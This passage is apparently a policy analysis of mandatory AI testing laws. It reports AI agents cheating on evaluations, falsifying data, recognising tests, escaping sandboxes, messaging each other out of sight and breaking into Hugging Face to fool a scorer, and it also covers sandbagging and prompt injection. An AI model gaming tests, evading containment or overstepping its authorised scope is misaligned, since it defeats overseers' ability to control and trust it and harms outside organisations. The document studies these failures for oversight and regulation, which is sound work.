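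If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. The real number might be zero, but the test can't distinguish between the two. Larkfield would need about 3 million clean runs to lower the limit to one failure a day. That many runs may be affordable for short questions, but not for long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and 3 million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

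The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, that the test requests are a random sample of what real users will ask, that testers notice every failure, and that nothing changes after release. Real use breaks all of these assumptions:

- Attackers don't choose requests at random. They keep trying until something works, and if they post the method online, thousands of people can copy it.
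- Customers connect the model to new tools and give it jobs that nobody tested.
- A grader that spots only half of the failures doubles the limit, from 0.3% to 0.6%.
- The developer may update the model, so the old results describe a version that is no longer on sale.

Tests can also overstate how often a model will fail, because companies often run them without the filters and monitoring that they use in the real product.

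OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of the model's tests and safeguards, shows how much an attacker can gain by trying repeatedly. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, a security company, used attacks collected from its public contests and estimated that an attacker with 15 tries would succeed 8.5% of the time. The two tests differ in several ways, but real attackers would probably behave more like Gray Swan's, since they would also reuse attacks that had worked before.

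A more realistic test is to replay real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, and let Astra do the next step with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases of seriously unwanted behaviour, such as deleting data without permission or switching off monitoring, or about 630 per million tasks. The monitor found no case of the worst kind, in which the behaviour is part of a broader harmful plan. By the same arithmetic as before, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as about 55 per million tasks. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks are not a direct guide to how customers will use the model.

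Small tests can miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research job in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

### When a model cheats on the test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran into a different problem. The model often exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) had not detected as much cheating in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

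| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. This judgement was reasonable, but a regulator might hesitate to base a licence on it, particularly because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its private information.

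Sol's kind of cheating was not unusual. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers can fix the bugs they know about, but a better model may find others, and undetected cheating is scored as success.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less in tests, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot show whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

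### When a model recognises the test

AI models can behave differently when they detect a test, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. Testers may then learn little about how a model normally behaves. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions that the situation looks like a test.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding mistakes or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed this idea from the reasoning, covert behaviour went up, and when they added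 it, covert behaviour went down. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. In OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed every case in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI could remove only the cases where the models wrote about a test, and it also found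 that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In September AISI reported on simulations that gave Astra a difficult security exercise and the chance to attack software that was off limits. Astra carried out a complete attack on that software in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The models could not reach any real system, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, but models from other companies have wrongly described real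 systems as simulated before attacking them.

OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut that involved attacking a system outside the assignment. Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI could point to this result as evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, while AISI's simulation suggested that it was more dangerous. Both results may be right for the situations tested, but an official who had seen only one would have formed the wrong general impression.

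The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chaired, similarly says that test results before release do not reliably predict how models perform in the real world. It also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, raised a similar concern, telling AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

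### Tests that changed a decision

Tests are still useful, and the best evidence is a model that OpenAI never released. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the reporting did not identify them.

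The model had improved in other ways. It was less likely to give up when a task got hard, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI expected to make money from the model but decided not to sell it after seeing the results. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, Bloomberg reported.

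This is good evidence that tests can catch a bad model. It is weaker evidence that models that pass are safe, because OpenAI chose the tests and the passing standard, and outsiders can't check how close GPT-6.2 came to failing. We also don't know what GPT-6.1 would have done if customers had used it. A law could still require developers to run such tests and hold back any model that clearly fails, without treating a pass as proof of safety. That law would have stopped GPT-6.1 even if OpenAI had wanted to release it, provided that the law used the same passing standard.

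### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who oppose licensing, think much of this testing addresses the wrong question. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) applies their point about scam emails to safety in general, and compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for harm. They would use tests mainly as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

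A safety certificate for Astra would not mean much if it ignored the instructions the model is given, because instructions can change how a model behaves. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces where they could make unauthorised purchases or leak data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such harm in 18.8% of cases, but in 8.0% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to stop and ask the user. The wording of an instruction can matter even more. In AISI figures that OpenAI published, Astra went after targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 after AISI ruled out such access more explicitly.

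But the choice of model also mattered in the workplace test. Without the policy, Astra caused harm in 3.4% of cases, a lower rate than Sol's with the policy. On Zero Energy, every model faced the same network, but Sol never broke in, while both versions of Astra did so every time they finished.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for abilities that a model doesn't have. If a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, it is safe in that respect wherever people use it. AISI has published a template for this kind of "inability" argument about hacking. An inability argument no longer works once a model becomes capable enough, as Astra has, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards will hold in a particular setting. AISI calls a structured argument of this kind a safety case.

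A regulator could address both points by testing the model for dangerous abilities and then judging the product, including its filters, tools and users. It would have to repeat this assessment whenever the developer changed any of these significantly. It would also have to consider theft, because someone who steals the model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### Tests that predict incidents

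Much of this disagreement is about facts, and better evidence could narrow it. Evaluators could publish how often they expect specific failures to occur before a release, then compare their forecasts with what happened. The case for mandatory testing would be much stronger if models that did badly in tests later caused more incidents per million uses, but if there were no connection, the tests would mostly produce paperwork.

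OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks is already close to a forecast. It implies that Astra should cause about half as many serious problems as Sol when OpenAI's staff use it for coding. The replay was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked another AI model to pick the real record out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI monitors its real traffic, so it could publish whether the problems fell by half and let an outsider check the count.

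This would work best for common, minor failures. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so evaluators would have to judge the risk of them from near misses and smaller incidents. These could mislead evaluators if their causes are different. For example, studying a model that sometimes deletes files by mistake may teach evaluators little about one that would help a terrorist.

Researchers can also test evaluators by giving them models with a known hidden problem. AISI did this in 2025 to find out whether evaluators could spot sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Briefly training a model on a correct example consistently brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging,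 which raised false alarms. The same exercise would work for other hidden dangers, and a law could require evaluators to pass it before they get a licence.

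## Is release the right moment to test?

Most testing proposals put the main check just before release, which can be the wrong time even for a good test. Senator Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency 21 days with a model before it goes on sale, and Trump's order allows up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. But OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in, so that model would probably never have reached either check.

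A check at release comes too late for anything that goes wrong earlier. A thief can steal a model from the laboratory, or the model can escape during a test. Companies also use new models themselves before releasing them. Larkfield finished training its model in February and launched it in April, so its staff could have let it write and run code inside the company for two months before the public saw the model or a safety report.

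Testing at release comes too early to catch harms that depend on what customers and attackers do afterward. Fable 5 had undergone long testing, but three days after its release, the government restricted it over a weakness that Amazon's researchers had reportedly found.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off its usual filters to see what the models could do without them. It meant to isolate the agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, from the internet and from each other.

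According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal software service in May. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy use by the agents knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of the service. The company made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

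Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they went from running commands on one part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, examine more than a thousand records of the agents' work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the test's automatic scorer. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they recognised that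 the attack was outside their task and unethical.

Hugging Face found the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity in OpenAI's systems started an investigation that traced the break-in to its agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and told the public on 21 July.

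An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent and used by only a few employees, drove most of the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been available to selected partners since late June, but the test used copies with fewer safeguards than the partners' version. OpenAI argues that the protections in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, a check of the finished product would have examined a safer set-up than the one that failed.

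The independent report doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice. It was based on six days on site, and the company's response was outside its scope. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Other escapes in 2026

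On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model was internal, and the other two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were commercial by the time of the disclosure, though Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected customers.

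On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI had not released the version it was training. The company stopped the run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models could use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

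The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. These include escapes from tests, faked results and other disobedience, so not all were like the one in July. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI disclosed the July incident voluntarily. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

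The reason is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none of these. One of the models was unreleased, but the law's reporting rule covers any frontier model, and the text in AGORA's database requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, split it into three conditions and doubted that the incident met them all:

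- **The model used deception against its developer.** When they wrote in July, the public had little evidence on this. In August Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, though to fool the scorer rather than people.
- **This happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception, so the incident probably meets this condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exception in the statute is narrower than that.
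- **It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.** The damage at Hugging Face was far below the statute's threshold of $1 billion. On the other hand, the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control among the causes of a catastrophe, and the agents did both.

The state's reading was reasonable on 10 August, but the evidence published on 26 August makes it harder to defend. A company should not have to settle questions like these before telling the state that its agents have broken into another business. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so they will have the same problem when their laws take effect.

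Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It might have, because its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument. California's Attorney General has opened an investigation into the hack. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, including by adding security protections throughout a model's development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

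### What the federal bills would have done

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have required OpenAI to join the Energy Department's testing programme. Officials could have requested the research model's code and weights while it was still in the laboratory, but only if they knew it existed. The bill's ban on deployment would not have affected a model that stayed inside the company.

The FRONTIER Act would have done more, because its 72-hour reporting rule covers a loss of control even if nobody is hurt (text from Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). OpenAI found the takeover of its software service on 5 July. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face.

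If OpenAI had recognised what had happened and reported it, an official might have asked why it had already restarted the tests. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. A reporting duty can give people inside a company a reason to pass bad news upwards, but it can't guarantee that they will recognise it.

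The July version of the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to BillTrack50. That power requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and few officials would have seen one in a crashed software service. Fathom had asked for powers to make companies fix gaps earlier. Trahan's proposed revisions of 19 November would let officials order corrections, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues. The revisions would also require reports of near misses, which might have included the unauthorised internet access in May.

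Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act also covers near misses, meaning serious events that were reasonably likely to happen and were prevented only by luck or an outsider, rather than by the developer's own safeguards (Rep. Moran's office, 2026).

### Duties before release

Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus more on models that the public cannot use. A developer's internal models are often its most capable, may have fewer safeguards, and can help build the next generation. They suggest regular reports on these models instead of a single report at launch, partly because a launch deadline encourages companies to rush their risk assessments. They also warn that if a company must report only what its assessments find, it may assess less, so the law has to set a minimum amount of assessment.

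Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, responded to the Hugging Face incident by seeking to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He wanted the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, but by the middle of that month Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

Containment is easier to inspect than a model's intentions, because an inspector can try to reach the internet from inside a test environment without knowing what the model would do there. After the incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from this part of its research systems and concluded that safeguards should not depend on one another. But strict isolation interferes with research tasks that need web access or outside software. A rule could allow those connections for ordinary work and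 forbid them when a company tests a model's hacking ability with the filters off.

Another possibility is to require a safety case before a large training run, an idea that OpenAI took up in September. The developer would have to argue in writing, with evidence, that the run will not cause serious harm. Because the developer cannot know in advance exactly what the model will be able to do, much of the argument would have to rest on containment and monitoring. It could update the case at fixed points during training.

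A safety case for the July tests would presumably have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet or each other. Both claims had already proved false in May. The safety case would have helped only if someone had been required to check it against such evidence and stop the work if the evidence contradicted it. That person should probably not also be responsible for finishing the model on time.

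The AI Kill Switch Act would require shutdown methods that could include cutting off users, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter, compared such controls to the brakes that let people drive cars fast, in a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office.

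In June, OpenAI's staff knew about the suspicious run and decided to let it continue, so an off switch alone would not have prevented the attack. It might have shortened the clean-up, because a company that must be able to switch a model off has to know where every copy is running. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 20 July and by 23 July had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but it later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

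### Duties after release

Monitoring and recall are the obvious tools for harms that appear only after launch. Developers can watch for misuse of a model that runs on their own computers, change its safeguards and withdraw it. Anthropic showed in June that it could cut off every customer within hours. A recall of this kind of AI could be much faster and more complete than a car recall, because carmakers have to persuade owners to bring their cars in for repair.

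Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. The bill deals with agents already in use. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidelines on how organisations can track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide which uses are acceptable. These guidelines could help a company like Hugging Face recognise an intruder sooner, but they would do little to control an agent whose developer doesn't know it has escaped.

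### Why release still matters

Release is at least easy to see, because customers, competitors and officials all know when a company starts selling a model. But in May, only people inside OpenAI could have known that agents were leaving each other notes. To watch every training run, a regulator would need inspectors in the building or constant access to the company's records, and either could expose trade secrets or create new ways to steal a model.

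A release is also a clear event that a law can attach a penalty to. A court can tell whether a company sold a model without the required test. It is much harder to say when an experiment becomes internal deployment. A few researchers may try a model on Monday, and hundreds of their colleagues may be using it to write software by Friday. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and no official could have approved each one.

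The number of people with access to a model also usually jumps at release. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent is already dangerous if one malicious employee can use it, but far more people could misuse it once it is on sale.

The case for testing at release is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. Neither a kill switch nor a recall works on those copies, so the developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before publication. A company that sells access to a model it runs on its own computers can correct a mistake later. This is a good reason to require a stricter check before a company publishes weights than before it opens a service it can switch off.

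None of this helps with a model that breaks out during testing. A law that requires more tests before release could make such escapes more common, because the most informative hacking tests use capable models with their filters off. Government testers would face the same danger as OpenAI if they ran these tests. Any law that requires them should therefore set containment rules for whoever runs them, effective before the first test starts.

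## What would mandatory testing cost in speed, competition and the race with China?

Even a useful test takes time and money. In August David Sacks attacked the idea of a body, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers, that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that it would slow companies down "horribly", protect the largest ones and let China win, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

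### Seven weeks at the top

The research group Epoch AI combines many test scores into one index of how capable a model is. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median leader had held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest in that period, for just over three months.

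An imaginary company, Larkfield, has a model that would normally lead for 49 days before a rival releases a better one. A 30-day government review that starts when Larkfield is ready to launch would cut that lead by 61%, to 19 days. With a 90-day review, Larkfield would never lead, because the rival would launch 41 days before it.

This is the worst case for Larkfield, because the review starts late and the rival escapes it. Larkfield spent about 60 days between training and launch on its own tests and preparations. If officials work during those 60 days, or if the rival has to wait too, the numbers change a lot:

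| When the review happens | Days in the lead with a 30-day review | Days in the lead with a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| After Larkfield's own tests, with no review for the rival | 19 | 0 |
| Alongside Larkfield's own tests, with no review for the rival | 49 | 19 |
| After each company's own tests, with the same review for both | 49 | 49 |

In the last row the companies keep their positions, but customers get both models 30 or 90 days late. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so customers would be about 1.2 points behind with a 30-day delay and 3.5 points behind with a 90-day delay. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points more than GPT-5 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Most people would hardly notice a 30-day wait, but a hospital waiting for a model that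 finds flaws in its software might.

A company's position on the index also doesn't measure how much money it makes. Larkfield would keep selling its older models during the review, and a company's leading model sometimes loses first place to that company's next model.

Sacks himself seems to accept that a short review need not delay releases. When Trump cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, Sacks called it "a game changer" because companies could comply without postponing releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also understood the order to cover only models with a big jump in hacking ability, and that limit matters as much as the length of the review.

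His worry about queues is reasonable, though. If six companies each had six launches a year, 30-day reviews would keep three teams of testers busy almost every day, so a few launches in the same month would create a backlog. Ninety-day reviews would need about nine teams just to keep up. Whether companies have to wait would depend mainly on how many testers Congress pays for.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one, according to an Axios column reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This pause could delay each generation more than the last, whereas a review before release delays every launch by the same amount. If every generation takes 180 days to build and depends heavily on the one before, a 90-day pause would cut the number of generations in three years from six to four. The real slowdown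 would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the pause.

The government could settle much of the argument about delay by publishing three dates for each model in its voluntary programme: when the developer finished its tests, when the review ended and when the model went on sale. Sacks is right about delay if companies often wait for weeks, and wait longer when several models arrive together. Reviews add little delay if they usually end before the developer is ready.

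### What happened when drugs had to wait

Drug approval has a much longer record. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law that made American companies wait for the FDA's approval. He found that the number of new drugs reaching patients each year had fallen by more than half. He estimated that patients lost far more from useful drugs that never arrived than they gained by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

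Much of the drop would have happened without the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. The difference still suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug.

Drug approval got faster after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers and had it work to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun (2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years. The study compares fast approval with slow approval, so it can't show whether requiring approval is better than not requiring it. But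 it does suggest that a well-funded regulator can avoid a lot of delay and still review products before they are sold.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. A strict 30-day limit on reviewing AI models could lead to similar problems by rushing reviewers.

These findings apply only partly to AI. A patient with no other treatment may die while waiting for a drug, but someone waiting for a new AI model can usually use the previous one. The FDA also normally aims to decide within about ten months of accepting an application, after years of trials, while most of the AI proposals involve waits of weeks.

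The harm a review prevents is harder to estimate for AI than for drugs, because economists can count the patients a bad drug hurt, but there hasn't been an AI catastrophe to study. A study like Peltzman's, applied to AI, would therefore measure the losses from delay and miss most of the possible benefit.

We can still estimate how much a review would have to reduce risk to justify the delay. If a new model is worth $20 billion a year more to the public than the one it replaces, a 90-day delay costs about $5 billion. If the model could cause a $10 trillion disaster, the review would break even by cutting the chance of that disaster by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. No existing test could measure such a small change in risk.

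### Who can afford the rules?

According to Ya Libnan, Sacks also argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of safety rules, but the makers of the many small custom models businesses now use can't. He gives no figure, but the logic is sound. If a set of rules costs every developer $5 million a year, Larkfield pays less than 1% of its $600 million in revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue pays half.

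Something like this happened with drugs. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that FDA rules badly hurt the research productivity of small American drug companies. The largest companies lost much less productivity, and gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

The best-known estimates of what AI rules cost come from Europe, and they disagree widely. In 2021 the European Commission, which had proposed the EU's AI Act, drew on a study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies to estimate that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the first study replied that the think tank had misused their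 numbers. Both estimates were about products such as software that sorts job applications, so neither is much help with frontier models.

As a rough estimate, a frontier test would cost about $420,000 per model, not counting the developer's own staff or any lost sales. Ten testers who cost $300,000 a year each would cost $250,000 for a month. A thousand long runs would add $168,000, at $168 each, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest hacking range.

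Renting the chips to train a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, assuming $2 an hour for a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second. The test would add 0.3% to that cost. But a company that spends $100,000 adapting an existing model for its own use would pay four times as much for the test as for the adaptation. So Sacks is right about small custom models if a law covers them. The law should make clear that a minor change to someone else's model does not make a company a frontier developer.

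### Where the thresholds fall

Revenue thresholds are meant to deal with this problem. A post defending Anthropic's position, archived by The Code, argues that the company's proposals slow the biggest companies and help smaller ones, and that California's SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. The exemption is only partial, but it does spare smaller companies the more expensive duties.

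Start-ups dispute that these exemptions spare them, according to Lawfare. They could be right even if the law never mentions start-ups, because large customers may demand the same safety documents from every supplier, and a start-up that builds on a covered model has to wait whenever that model is late.

Compute thresholds are harder to get right. In October, Sacks complained that a bill written by Anthropic set the threshold at 10^25 operations and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). After Amodei's November essay, he again criticised the threshold, saying that leading models now use about 100 times as many operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). On the same assumptions as before, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which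 a well-funded start-up can afford.

Raising the line to 10^26 operations could instead leave out some of the strongest models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations. The estimate is speculative, but if it is right, GPT-5 would have fallen below the higher line.

No single threshold exempts every start-up and still covers every frontier model. This is a good reason to combine a compute threshold with financial tests, as Anthropic did in its June policy paper. If the October draft kept that paper's revenue and research-budget tests, a start-up could pass 10^25 operations and still be exempt until it became a very large business.

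### Why would an industry ask for rules?

Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). The economist George Stigler gave a reason for such suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit because it keeps competitors out. In the classic example, the board that regulated U.S. airlines let no new company join the major carriers for 40 years after 1938.

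Companies may also ask for rules for other reasons. A company may want to be more careful but fear that its rivals won't be. It may prefer a written law to surprise orders, as some executives did after the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. Or it may hope that a mild law now will prevent a stricter one later.

The companies' behaviour fits a mixture of these. Hindustan Times reported that, apart from Anthropic's support for SB 53, no leading developer had fully backed any major state or federal bill by mid-September. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, supports a political fund that helped to weaken the California and New York laws. Companies that wanted strict rules to drive out small competitors would probably have welcomed those bills, but the companies could also be waiting for a version that suits them better.

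Lobbying over the details would be more revealing. A company that wants protection from competitors would probably push to extend licences and audits to smaller firms. The post archived by The Code claims that Anthropic did the reverse, objecting when SB 1047 set its threshold too low, though the 10^25 threshold in the October draft makes that defence less convincing. If a testing law passes, the best evidence on Stigler's theory will be the number of new companies training powerful models. A sharp drop in America but not in countries without such a law would suggest the theory is right.

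### Models that anyone can download

Mandatory tests would probably burden developers of open models, who publish the weights, more than developers of closed ones. A company that runs its own model can use filters and monitoring to pass, but a realistic test must assess an open model without the safeguards that users can remove. The same safety standard would therefore hold back more open models than closed ones, and universities, start-ups and businesses with private data rely on open models.

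In July, Microsoft organised a letter defending open models, which 235 companies signed. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, the letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, he said he wants the same tests for every sufficiently capable model and no tests for weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

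Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if many open ones failed, even under a seemingly fair rule that treats both kinds alike. The administration instead told developers in August that it would leave open models out of its voluntary tests, according to Mint's *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*. This exempts open models even though, unlike closed ones, they can't be withdrawn after a mistake.

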